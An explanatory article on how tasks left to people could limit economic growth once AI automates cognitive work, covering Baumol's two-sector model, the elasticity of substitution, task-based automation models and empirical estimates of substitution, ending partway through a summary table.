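# Bottlenecks to Economic Growth After the Automation of Cognitive Work

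## The question, the basic terms and Baumol's original model

In the economics of growth, a bottleneck is something an economy needs and cannot quickly get more of, so it limits total output however fast everything else improves. Economists have studied bottlenecks since the 1960s, at first to explain why schooling, hospital care and live theatre kept getting more expensive while manufactured goods got cheaper. Interest has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of cognitive work, which is work that someone can do entirely through information, as a remote worker with a computer does. Physical work needs a body or a machine acting in a particular place, and includes skilled work such as surgery. If cognitive work becomes cheap and almost unlimited, output may still depend on physical work, on machines, energy and land, and on whatever people want only from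 other people.

Opinions differ widely on how much that would slow growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite predictions of 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 30% or more from other AI insiders. The current rate is about 2%, and their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5%. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, and experts expected only about 4% in a scenario where AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

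The experts in that survey disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Bottlenecks are a large part of the reason. In their written explanations, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists cite slow adoption, sectors where human labour is the constraint, and limits on energy, chips and construction. Other people think some form of explosive growth is likely, meaning growth of roughly 20% a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich economies.

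### Output, levels and growth rates

Output in this literature nearly always means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces for final use in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Its growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in real GDP within a working life.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
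|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4% | 18 years | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Moll and Imas recommend starting from the level, by deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%, which over 30 years would make people a hundred times as rich. The exercise is a good check on careless claims about growth, although someone who expects machines to build more machines very quickly may still accept the result.

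A related distinction is between level effects, which raise growth temporarily and leave output on a permanently higher path, and growth effects, which raise the growth rate permanently. For example, a technology has a level effect if it raises output by 20% over ten years and then produces no further gains. Growth runs about 1.8 percentage points higher for those ten years, then returns to its old rate. While a large level effect is under way, nobody can tell it from a growth effect by looking at the growth rate.

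Economists trace growth to its sources with a simple identity. Firms combine labour with capital (machines, buildings, software), and if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, then

growth of output = growth of TFP + capital share × growth of capital + labour share × growth of labour.

The capital share and the labour share are the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, very roughly one-third and two-thirds in rich countries. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs doesn't explain. With those shares, if capital grows by 3%, labour by 0.6% and output by 2.4%, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth, labour for 0.4, and TFP for the remaining 1. This residual includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as measurement errors.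 Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a broader measure because it also rises when workers get more capital.

Capital and computing power are accumulable inputs, meaning that an economy can invest part of this year's output to have more of them next year. Land area is a fixed factor because investment cannot enlarge it. The human workforce is also nearly fixed over a decade or two.

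### Complements, substitutes and σ

In a competitive market, an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. The share is therefore a good guide to the effects of small changes. It can be badly misleading for a hundredfold change, because shares themselves change, by an amount and in a direction that depend on how easily one input can replace another.

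The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this ease as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0 the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio, such as one driver per taxi, so extra taxis without drivers are useless. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and output needs some of each. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having none of the other. At σ = 1 each input's share of spending stays constant whatever happens to prices.

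The usual formula for combining two inputs X₁ and X₂ with a constant σ, giving them equal weight, is

Y = [½X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If we start with one unit of each input, so that Y = 1, and multiply X₁ by a hundred while holding X₂ fixed, output rises about thirtyfold when σ = 2, tenfold when σ = 1, and only to 1.98 when σ = 0.5. In the last case, output cannot exceed 2 however large X₁ becomes. When σ is below 1, the exponent on X₁ is negative, so a very large X₁ contributes a term close to zero and X₂ sets the limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe production with σ below 1 as a "weak link" arrangement. A weak link is an essential task or input that improves slowly and so limits total output. They use the idea in a task model, where output comes from a great many tasks and either labour or capital performs each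 one.

Suppose buyers initially split their spending equally between X₁ and X₂. With σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in X₁ relative to X₂ cuts the relative price of X₁ to one-hundredth of its earlier level. Buyers get ten times as much X₁ relative to X₂ at a hundredth of the relative price, so they now spend a tenth as much on X₁ as on X₂. The share of spending on X₁ falls from half to about 9%, while the share on X₂, which did not improve, rises to about 91%. The Baumol effect is the rise in the relative price of slow-improving activities, and often in their share of spending.

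### Baumol's two sectors

The name comes from William Baumol, a Princeton economist who had been studying the finances of the performing arts with William Bowen. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), Baumol turned the idea into a model of the whole economy because he wanted to explain why American cities were always short of money.

Baumol regarded only one of his four assumptions as essential, namely that economic activities fall into two types for reasons other than historical accident. In progressive activities, innovation, investment and large-scale production steadily raise output per hour, while in the others it rises only sporadically. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner neither know nor care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or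 less the product itself. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour in total, and playing it faster does not make it better. Baumol called the distinction a matter of degree, noting that the jet aeroplane had raised the productivity of a professor travelling from New York to California to give a lecture.

The other assumptions simplify the algebra. Labour is the only cost, wages in the two sectors move together because workers can change jobs, and money wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector.

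Call the two parts of the economy the slow sector and the fast sector. With L₁ and L₂ workers, their outputs at time t are

Y₁ = aL₁ (slow) and Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt) (fast),

where a and b are constants and r is the fast sector's rate of productivity growth. The wage is W = W₀e^(rt). The cost of one unit of output is the wage bill divided by output, which gives

C₁ = W₀e^(rt)/a and C₂ = W₀/b.

In the fast sector, productivity rises as quickly as the wage, so unit cost stays constant. In the slow sector, productivity does not rise, so unit cost climbs with the wage, without limit. The ratio of the slow sector's unit cost to the fast sector's is C₁/C₂ = (b/a)e^(rt). The wage cancels out, so the ratio holds whatever happens to wages, as long as both sectors pay the same. The relative cost of a concert or a school lesson doubles every 35 years if r is 2% a year, and every three and a half years if r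 is 20%. The slow sector's costs rise even though its workers are no less productive than before, because it has to match what they could earn elsewhere.

The outcome depends on how buyers divide their spending. Suppose first that they keep the ratio of spending on the two goods constant (σ = 1). The division of workers then stays constant too, and Y₁/Y₂ shrinks towards zero as productivity in the fast sector rises. Baumol thought this would probably happen to activities that people can do without. He expected stately houses, made-to-measure clothes and perhaps haute cuisine to dwindle into luxuries or be left to amateurs.

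Now suppose that people insist on consuming the two goods in a fixed ratio, either because demand hardly responds to price or because a government subsidises the slow sector. Write the fixed ratio as (b/a)(Y₁/Y₂) = K. Substituting the output equations gives L₁ = K·L₂·e^(rt), and since the two workforces add up to L,

L₁ = L·Ke^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)) and L₂ = L/(1 + Ke^(rt)).

As t grows, L₁ approaches the whole workforce and L₂ approaches zero. Each year the fast sector needs fewer people to keep pace, and they go to the sector that can expand only by hiring. Total output is proportional to e^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt)), and its growth rate works out at

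g = r/(1 + Ke^(rt)),

which falls towards zero.

To illustrate the ceiling, suppose a = b = 1 and K = 1, so that people want the same number of units of each good. At the start, half of the workforce is in each sector, and each sector produces L/2. The slow sector can never produce more than L, even if everybody works there. The fast sector's output must match the slow sector's, so it has the same limit. The economy can therefore at most double, however long progress continues. Here is the path if the fast sector's productivity grows by 20% a year.

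| Year | Fast-sector productivity (start = 1) | Workforce in the slow sector | Output of each good | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.50L | 10% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.73L | 5.4% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.88L | 2.4% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% | 0.98L | 0.4% |

With r at 2%, the economy passes through the same allocations of labour and levels of output ten times more slowly, so its growth rates are a tenth as high. Faster productivity growth in the fast sector brings output near its ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling. In the terms used earlier, endless progress in one sector has produced a level effect. But the table also shows several years of growth that would be extraordinary in any rich country, so the model alone is not an argument against a short boom.

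Baumol's confident forecasts from this model have a mixed record. He expected college costs and city budgets to keep rising whatever administrators did. He also classed retailing among the activities with little room for lasting productivity gains, despite self-service and supermarkets. That classification turned out to be wrong. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Quarterly Industry-Level Labor Productivity Data for the U.S.* (2025), the category that includes online shops is among the biggest contributors to American productivity growth both before and after 2020. An activity can therefore leave the slow sector when somebody finds a different way of doing it. This matters for AI because several of Baumol's leading examples of stagnation, including teaching, consist largely of cognitive work. If machines learn to do that work well, the slow sector will contain different activities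 from the ones he described.

### Why a shrinking share mutes fast progress

In Baumol's fixed-ratio economy the growth rate equals r multiplied by the fraction of workers in the fast sector, L₂/L. Since labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same wage, that fraction is also the fast sector's share of spending. This is a special case of the rule that statisticians use to measure real growth in actual economies:

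g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the growth of sector i's real output and sᵢ is its share of total spending (strictly, of value added, meaning the value of what a sector sells minus what it buys from other firms). The statisticians update the shares as they go.

An industry that makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 50% a year adds 5 percentage points to national growth. If its prices then collapse and its share falls to 1%, the same 50% growth adds half a percentage point. Weighting industries by current prices makes sense because a price indicates what one more unit is worth to a buyer. When something is so abundant that another unit is worth almost nothing, doubling the quantity adds little.

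Measured growth depends on the choice of weights. If σ is between 0 and 1, people buy relatively more of the fast sector's good as it gets cheaper, but not enough to keep up their spending on it. The quantity they buy rises forever while its share of spending goes to zero, so growth measured with current-price weights also falls to zero. Measured at first-year prices, the same economy would seem to grow forever, because every unit of the good would still be valued at the price it had when it was scarcer.

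### The drag in American data

To find out how much this has cost in practice, one has to separate productivity growth within industries from the effect of shifts between them. Nordhaus (2002) set out the method. One part of the calculation is a fixed-weight index, the growth the economy would have had if every industry had kept its initial share. Another part, which can go by the name of composition drag, multiplies the change in each industry's share by that industry's productivity growth. It is negative when spending moves towards industries that improve slowly. (Nordhaus's own label for it is the "Baumol effect", the same words that describe the rise in relative prices.)

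*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus 2008) then tested the theory on American industry data for 1948–2001. Relative prices clearly rose in industries with stagnant technology, as the model requires, and those industries' real output fell relative to the rest of the economy. The fall in relative output counts against the bleakest version of the model, in which growth slides to zero because the ratio of outputs is held fixed. Americans instead bought relatively less of what had become expensive. Several industries with slow productivity growth still gained share of spending or employment, and the changing mix of industries did slow overall growth.

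The fullest measurement of its size is by Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), whose *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* covers 63 industries from 1949 to 2019. They objected that the data behind the 2008 study count hours without adjusting for skill. A thought experiment that moves workers between industries then has to assume that a cleaner who moves into software immediately acquires a programmer's skills. They instead used data that weight each kind of labour by its pay, and estimated how fast productivity would have grown if industries had kept their average shares of 1948–52.

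Without the drag, annual TFP growth would have been 0.81% instead of 0.57%, and TFP in 2019 would have been 18% higher. The drag of 0.24 points a year removed about three-tenths of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. The drag on labour productivity growth was smaller, at 0.16 points a year. Duernecker and colleagues consider these magnitudes in line with earlier estimates, including those of the 2008 study. The effect on TFP growth varied over time, at 0.09 points in the 1950s, 0.48 in the 1980s and 0.13 in the 2010s.

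They expect the drag to stay small. Most of the past drag came from the shift from goods to services, and goods are now only about a fifth of the American economy, so little of that shift remains. They also divided services into industries with above-average and below-average productivity growth. In their calibrated model, households treat the two groups as substitutes, so if slow services become too expensive, people switch to the others and the slow services never take over the economy. This result may not generalize, because it concerns broad bundles of services, each mixing cognitive and physical work, over decades when the productivity gap between them was modest. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) project that the drag will fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where service industries with stagnant productivity are expanding strongly.

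The Chicago Fed data extend the American record to 2024, and in them the composition drag has almost disappeared. Between 2006 and 2024, spending overall did not visibly shift towards industries with slow productivity growth. Working hours did shift towards education and towards arts and leisure, activities Baumol wrote about that produce relatively little value per hour. Before 2020, this shift lowered labour productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The series leaves out government because statisticians value most public services at cost, so measured productivity there cannot rise. This exclusion is sensible, but it removes the police and much of the schooling that the 1967 paper was about.

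Baumol's result also depends on who buys the slow sector's output. In his model consumers buy it directly, but many services are sold to other firms. If accountants become 1% more productive each year and the manufacturers who hire them 3%, the finished product benefits from both improvements. Moving workers into accounting can then raise aggregate productivity growth, as long as accounting improves at least a little. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* considers this point, and the difficulty of measuring productivity in services at all, in light of the empirical studies.

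The historical drag of a quarter of a percentage point is not a reliable guide to the drag under AI, because the drag is the change in shares multiplied by the gap in productivity growth. In the post-war United States, that gap was usually a few percentage points. If cognitive industries improved by 20% a year while the rest did not improve, a fall of 10 percentage points in their share of spending would lower national growth by 2 percentage points.

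### Slow growth and high living standards

In an economy of Baumol's type, growth can fall to near zero after a long period of large gains. It slows because the fast sector's output has become so plentiful that people no longer spend much on it. By then, people may be far richer than their grandparents and live very different daily lives. Some economists object to using Baumol's argument to play down AI because slow growth can follow such large gains.

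One can work out how much richer. Let the slow sector begin with a share s of spending, and let the fast sector's good fall in price, measured in hours of work, to a fraction p of its starting level. With a constant σ below 1, the cost of living in hours of work falls from 1 to

P = [s + (1 − s)p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)).

As p goes to zero, P approaches s^(1/(1−σ)), so an hour's pay ends up buying (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) times as much as it did at the start. With s = 1/2, it buys twice as much when σ = 0, as found above, 4 times as much when σ = 0.5, 32 times when σ = 0.8, and about a thousand times when σ = 0.9. Measured growth tends to zero in all these cases, but more slowly when substitution is easier. If the fast sector improves by 20% a year, growth after ten years is 2.4% with σ = 0 and 5.4% with σ = 0.5.

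The objection therefore shows that "not much will change" doesn't follow from "growth will slow down". It is weaker against the economists who forecast 4% growth, because their claim is about measured GDP over a decade or two, and a fourfold gain spread over 50 years is growth of under 3% a year. It also doesn't help a finance ministry, which has to pay interest on its debt out of measured income. The gain in living standards also depends heavily on σ. Someone who thinks σ is close to zero can accept the whole argument and still expect AI to do little more than double living standards if the slow sector starts with half of spending.

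Measured growth may be a poor guide to living standards. Growth added up over the years tracks them exactly only if people divide their spending in the same way whether they are rich or poor. But Duernecker and colleagues find that the slow-growing services are luxuries, so people spend a larger share of their income on them as they get richer. Statisticians also struggle to price new kinds of goods.

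σ can also change over time. When productivity grows much faster in one sector than in another, firms can profit by finding a product from the faster sector that does the slower sector's job. The performing arts, which Baumol studied, are a good example. Five musicians still need half an hour to play a half-hour quintet, so people who want to hear it live must pay for two and a half hours of labor. But Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity, and anyone content with a recording can now hear the piece for almost nothing.

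## How tasks left to people cap the gain from automation

Baumol's model takes as given which activities improve quickly and which do not. Economists studying AI need a model that allows work to pass from people to machines, as task models do, because much of their disagreement is about how much work will pass.

### From Zeira's model to weak links

This literature began with a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In the simplified form that Aghion and colleagues give, output is

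Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ,

where each X is the amount of one task, each exponent is that task's weight, the weights add up to 1, and A is the general level of technology. One unit of labour performs one unit of any task. Once somebody automates a task, a unit of capital can perform it instead. If firms then assign K units of capital and L units of labour in the best way, output becomes (apart from an unimportant constant)

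Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where α is the combined weight of all the automated tasks.

Multiplying the tasks together like this amounts to assuming σ = 1, so capital's share of income is simply α. Long-run growth depends on α too, because a richer economy invests more. Let A grow at rate g. If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital per worker eventually grows as fast as output per worker, so output per worker grows at g_y = g + α·g_y, which gives

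g_y = g/(1 − α).

If g is 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when automated tasks have a third of the weight and 3% when they have two-thirds. Automation since the Industrial Revolution should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share of income. But Aghion and colleagues point out that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one fix, in which people invent new tasks for workers as fast as they automate old ones, so α need not rise. Aghion and colleagues instead keep the list of tasks fixed and set σ below 1, which brings Baumol's argument into the model. As machines make a task cheaper, its share of spending then shrinks, which can offset the effect of automating more tasks.

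### The choice between a worker and a machine

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more general version, in which machines and people can be better at some tasks than at others. For a list of n tasks it is

Y = Z · [a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ.

Here Z is technology that raises productivity in every task, and aᵢ is the importance of task i. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms assign to the task, and mᵢ and hᵢ are how much of the task one unit of capital and one unit of labour can do. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task (the second equation), but the tasks are complements because σ is below 1 (the first equation). In a hospital, software might write a discharge letter as well as a doctor, but more letters can't make up for a hip operation that nobody performs.

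A firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper. With a wage w and a rental cost of capital r, capital performs task i when

r/mᵢ ≤ w/hᵢ.

Say a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices in that time, at $3 each. A system that rents for $20 an hour and processes five invoices in that time costs $4 per invoice, so the clerk keeps the job. The system replaces the clerk if its rent falls below $15 an hour, even at half the clerk's speed. It also replaces the clerk if the clerk's wage rises above $40 an hour, so rising wages of the kind Baumol described encourage automation.

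When machines improve gradually, a firm automates a task at the moment when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti prove that such smooth automation contributes exactly zero to TFP growth at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business since 1950.

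The first equation limits output in the same way as it did with two inputs. When machines can do an unlimited amount of some task, that task's term in the brackets shrinks to zero. The other terms keep output finite, even if machines can do unlimited amounts of 99% of the tasks. Economists often trace this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

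### Two opposing forces on capital's share

How much of national income goes to the owners of machines depends on a race between automation and the falling cost of what machines produce. Aghion and colleagues show this most clearly, because in their version all tasks have equal weight and a unit of capital or labour does one unit of any task it can do. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines perform, then

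capital share / labour share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ).

Automating more tasks raises the first factor, but adding machines lowers the second, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend less on them in total.

If σ = 0.5, machines do half of the tasks, and there are two units of capital for each unit of labour, capital's share is one-third. If the capital stock then doubles and firms automate no new tasks, the share falls to 20%. If firms instead automate another 9% of all tasks with the machines they already have, it rises to 50%. If both changes happen together, it stays at one-third.

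Automation also spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so each automated task has fewer of them, and concentrates workers on the tasks that remain. When tasks are complements, this concentration is valuable because it puts more people on the scarce tasks. Aghion and colleagues therefore describe automation as augmenting labour and depleting capital, the reverse of what one might expect. Automation still raises output, provided that more capital than labour is available per task.

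In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so automation approaches 100% without reaching it. Capital's share of income levels off at about one-third, and workers still earn the other two-thirds even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks. This result requires a moderate pace of automation. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share can approach 100%.

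Jones and Tonetti looked for this race in American data. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks each industry has always needed and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, and at least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened.

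They call the measurement of automated tasks "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and it is no longer clear that freezing automation would have done much harm. The finding that capital's share moved only slightly is more reliable, because it comes from official accounts.

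### What infinite productivity in some tasks is worth

With this model one can ask what AI would add if it became infinitely good at part of the economy's work. Jones and Tonetti sort the tasks into a group F, which becomes free, and a group R, which stays as it is. Output then satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a_F · Y_F^((σ−1)/σ) + a_R · Y_R^((σ−1)/σ).

In competitive markets, each term on the right divided by the left-hand side is that group's cost share. Call the cost share of F s, so that the share of R is 1 − s. When Y_F becomes infinite its term vanishes, and the new level of output, Y*, satisfies

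Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = a_R · Y_R^((σ−1)/σ).

Dividing this by the original equation leaves (Y*/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s, and therefore

Y*/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The formula is useful because it needs only two numbers, σ and the tasks' current share of costs. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour earns half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP.

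| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited free software would make the country less than 1% richer, and unlimited free cognitive work would make it 19% richer (they report 18% because of rounding). Both would raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

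Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote both papers, has a rule of thumb that an infinite amount of some task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule holds for small shares when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. At 0.3 the gain is less than half the share, and at 0.75 it is about three times the share. Estimates of σ range widely enough to include all three values. As σ approaches 1, the gain goes to infinity for any share above zero.

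The multiple also rises steeply as s approaches 1. Jones wrote in slides for a May 2026 talk that making 17 of the 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links cost the same, s is 85%, and the formula gives a multiple of 2.3 at σ = 0.3 and 6.7 at σ = 0.5. These effects are modest only compared with the infinite strength of the 17 links, since an economy that more than doubles has changed a great deal. Making two of the other three links infinitely strong as well would raise the multiple to 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 0.5.

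### When the freed workers take other jobs

Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes". Taken literally, this means that everyone whose work AI can now do for free either keeps doing it or does nothing, while hospitals and building sites employ as many people as before. That is a strange assumption for an economy in which physical work is now the scarce resource.

The opposite case is easy to derive from the same equations, though Jones and Tonetti do not include it in this exercise. Tasks with a cost share of s use a fraction s of the economy's labour and capital, measured by value. Let all of it move to the remaining tasks, in proportion to their size, and be as productive there as the labour and capital already in place. The remaining tasks then have 1/(1−s) times as many resources, and Y_R rises by the same factor. Once the other tasks are free, output is proportional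 to Y_R. The full multiple is therefore

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1−s) = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)).

For the cognitive third of the economy, output rises by a factor of about 1.8 at σ = 0.3, 2.25 at σ = 0.5 and 5.1 at σ = 0.75. Letting workers move raises the gain at σ = 0.3 from 19% to 78%, so the assumption about where people go matters as much as a sizeable change in σ. The same formula described the gain in an hour's pay in Baumol's economy, where workers also moved freely. Output is still finite, but *Comment on Barnett (2025)* says of a similar model that workers who move can raise the level of a bottleneck.

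These figures are somewhat high for cognitive labour, because the third of GDP in the example consists entirely of wages. AI would free workers but not machines, and a new electrician needs a van and tools. If the physical workforce doubled but the capital stock stayed the same, the multiple would be about 1.5 at σ = 0.3 and 2 at σ = 0.5. Firms would then have good reason to invest, and if capital eventually grew in step with output, the multiples would reach 2.7 and 4. Building that much capital would take years, but the assumption of "no other changes" leaves out this large effect.

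Many of the freed workers would not move quickly, or would be worse at their new jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include this difficulty in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a task model of the years to 2030. Displaced cognitive workers have to search for jobs in other occupations, and a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. If people could change occupation freely, the two groups would earn the same, so the wage gap indicates how far this economy is from full reallocation.

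Even this model understates the difficulty of changing jobs, because a worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the going wage there, with no penalty for lost experience. Korinek and colleagues list this among their simplifications. A 50-year-old accountant who retrains as a plumber will probably earn and produce less than other plumbers for some years.

*Consequences of automating remote work*, published by the research group Epoch AI, considers a case between the two extremes. In it, Matthew Barnett classifies 34% of job tasks in the United States as remote work and assumes that half of the workers whom AI displaces from these tasks move to others. With σ = 0.5, output roughly doubles. For the same share of tasks, the two formulas above give a factor of 1.5 if nobody moves and 2.3 if everybody does. Barnett considers σ = 0.5 too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive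 growth redux* treats the assumption that no labour moves between tasks as a pessimistic option in its growth model.

Which formula is more accurate probably depends on the length of the period. Over five years, most displaced workers will still have only their current skills, so the lower multiple is a reasonable guide. Over 30 years, much of the workforce will be new, and young people can train for whatever work pays well, so the higher multiple is probably closer.

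Machines may also help people with the tasks that remain. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti rule this out, because in their model either a person or a machine performs each task, never both together. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant, for example, may be a better nurse. Dividing the work into smaller tasks can partly answer the objection, since the assistant then does the diagnosing and the nurse does the rest. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whose jobs involve much more than reading scans. But smaller tasks don't account for cases like a trainee electrician who learns the trade in half the time with AI instruction.

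The omission could have a large effect. Once cognitive work is unlimited, output is proportional to what the remaining tasks produce, so making those tasks 19% more productive raises output by another 19%. At σ = 0.3, that is the same as the whole gain from infinite cognitive work. Coey adds that firms would aim their research at whichever tasks had become the bottleneck, whereas in the model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

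### A hundred million times the computing power

Computing is the closest historical test of what happens when a task is automated almost without limit. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones writes that none of electric light, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet seems to have changed the long-run rate. He attributes this to weak links, meaning that the tasks still left to people limit the gain from automating the rest. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix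 to invert.

This example is less decisive than the size of the number suggests. If computing had a constant 4% share of income, as it would at σ = 1, a 100-million-fold increase would multiply output by only 100,000,000^0.04, or about 2.1, over half a century, even though no task in such an economy is a weak link.

Computing's share of income is better evidence. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business was about 3.7% before the dot-com boom, 4.3% at the boom's peak, and is 3.0% now. The share has fallen by almost a third since 2000 even though people kept finding new tasks for computers, which should have raised it. The fall is hard to explain unless σ for computing is below 1, though we can't tell from it how far below.

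Deciding which matrix to invert is cognitive work, so AI may be able to remove that weak link, though faster chips could not. Jones accepts this and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, including the physical tasks that need robots.

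## Evidence on how far one kind of work can replace another

Computing's falling share of income suggests that σ is below 1, but the size of a bottleneck depends heavily on how far below. Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ, but nearly all are for substitution between capital and labour. Applying them to cognitive and physical tasks takes further steps, each open to dispute.

### The main estimates

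Estimating σ is difficult because prices and technology change together. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines over a decade, and firms end up with 10% more capital per worker. If technology did not change, this implies σ = 1. But if better labour-saving machines came onto the market in the same decade, firms would have bought some of them even at the old wages, so the true σ is lower. Researchers therefore look for differences in wages or machine prices that have little to do with technology.

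*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compares American manufacturing plants in high-wage and low-wage areas. Plants that pay higher wages use somewhat more capital per worker. Higher wages also shift business from plants that rely on labour to plants that rely on machines. Oberfield and Raval add the two responses, so their elasticity of substitution is larger for manufacturing as a whole than for a typical plant. Because local wage differences tend to last, the method measures a fairly long-run response.

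Alwyn Young's *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity* (2025) studies American industries instead of plants, and treats the goods and services that firms buy from each other as a third input. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Sebastian Gechert and colleagues collected more than 3,000 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 after they correct for publication bias and give more weight to the methods they trust. The size of that correction depends partly on judgement, so 0.3 is less secure than the number of studies suggests.

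The best-known estimate of σ above 1 is from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). They found that labour's share of income fell more in countries where the price of machines fell faster, as would happen if σ is above 1. Gechert and colleagues regard comparisons between countries as one of the main reasons published estimates are too high.

Estimates for types of worker are closer to the question about AI. Korinek and colleagues set σ = 0.5 in their scenarios, which goes back to Anders Humlum's study of Danish firms, *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019). Humlum divided workers into three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates for occupations are above 1, including the one in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality* by Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel (2019). The estimates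 may differ partly because a single firm needs a certain mix of occupations, while customers in the wider economy can switch to products that require a different mix. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy's 1992 study of American wages also found that workers with and without a college education are substitutes.

Barnett tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks directly from the sudden move to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, the estimates range from 0.5 to 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3 at the bottom of this range and by a factor of 300 at the top, so we learn very little from these estimates. Also, only jobs that could be done remotely moved online in 2020, so we can't use them to determine whether any amount of remote work can make up for a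 missing electrician.

| Source | What can replace what | Evidence | Estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labour | 121 earlier studies | 0.3 (0.9 before corrections) |
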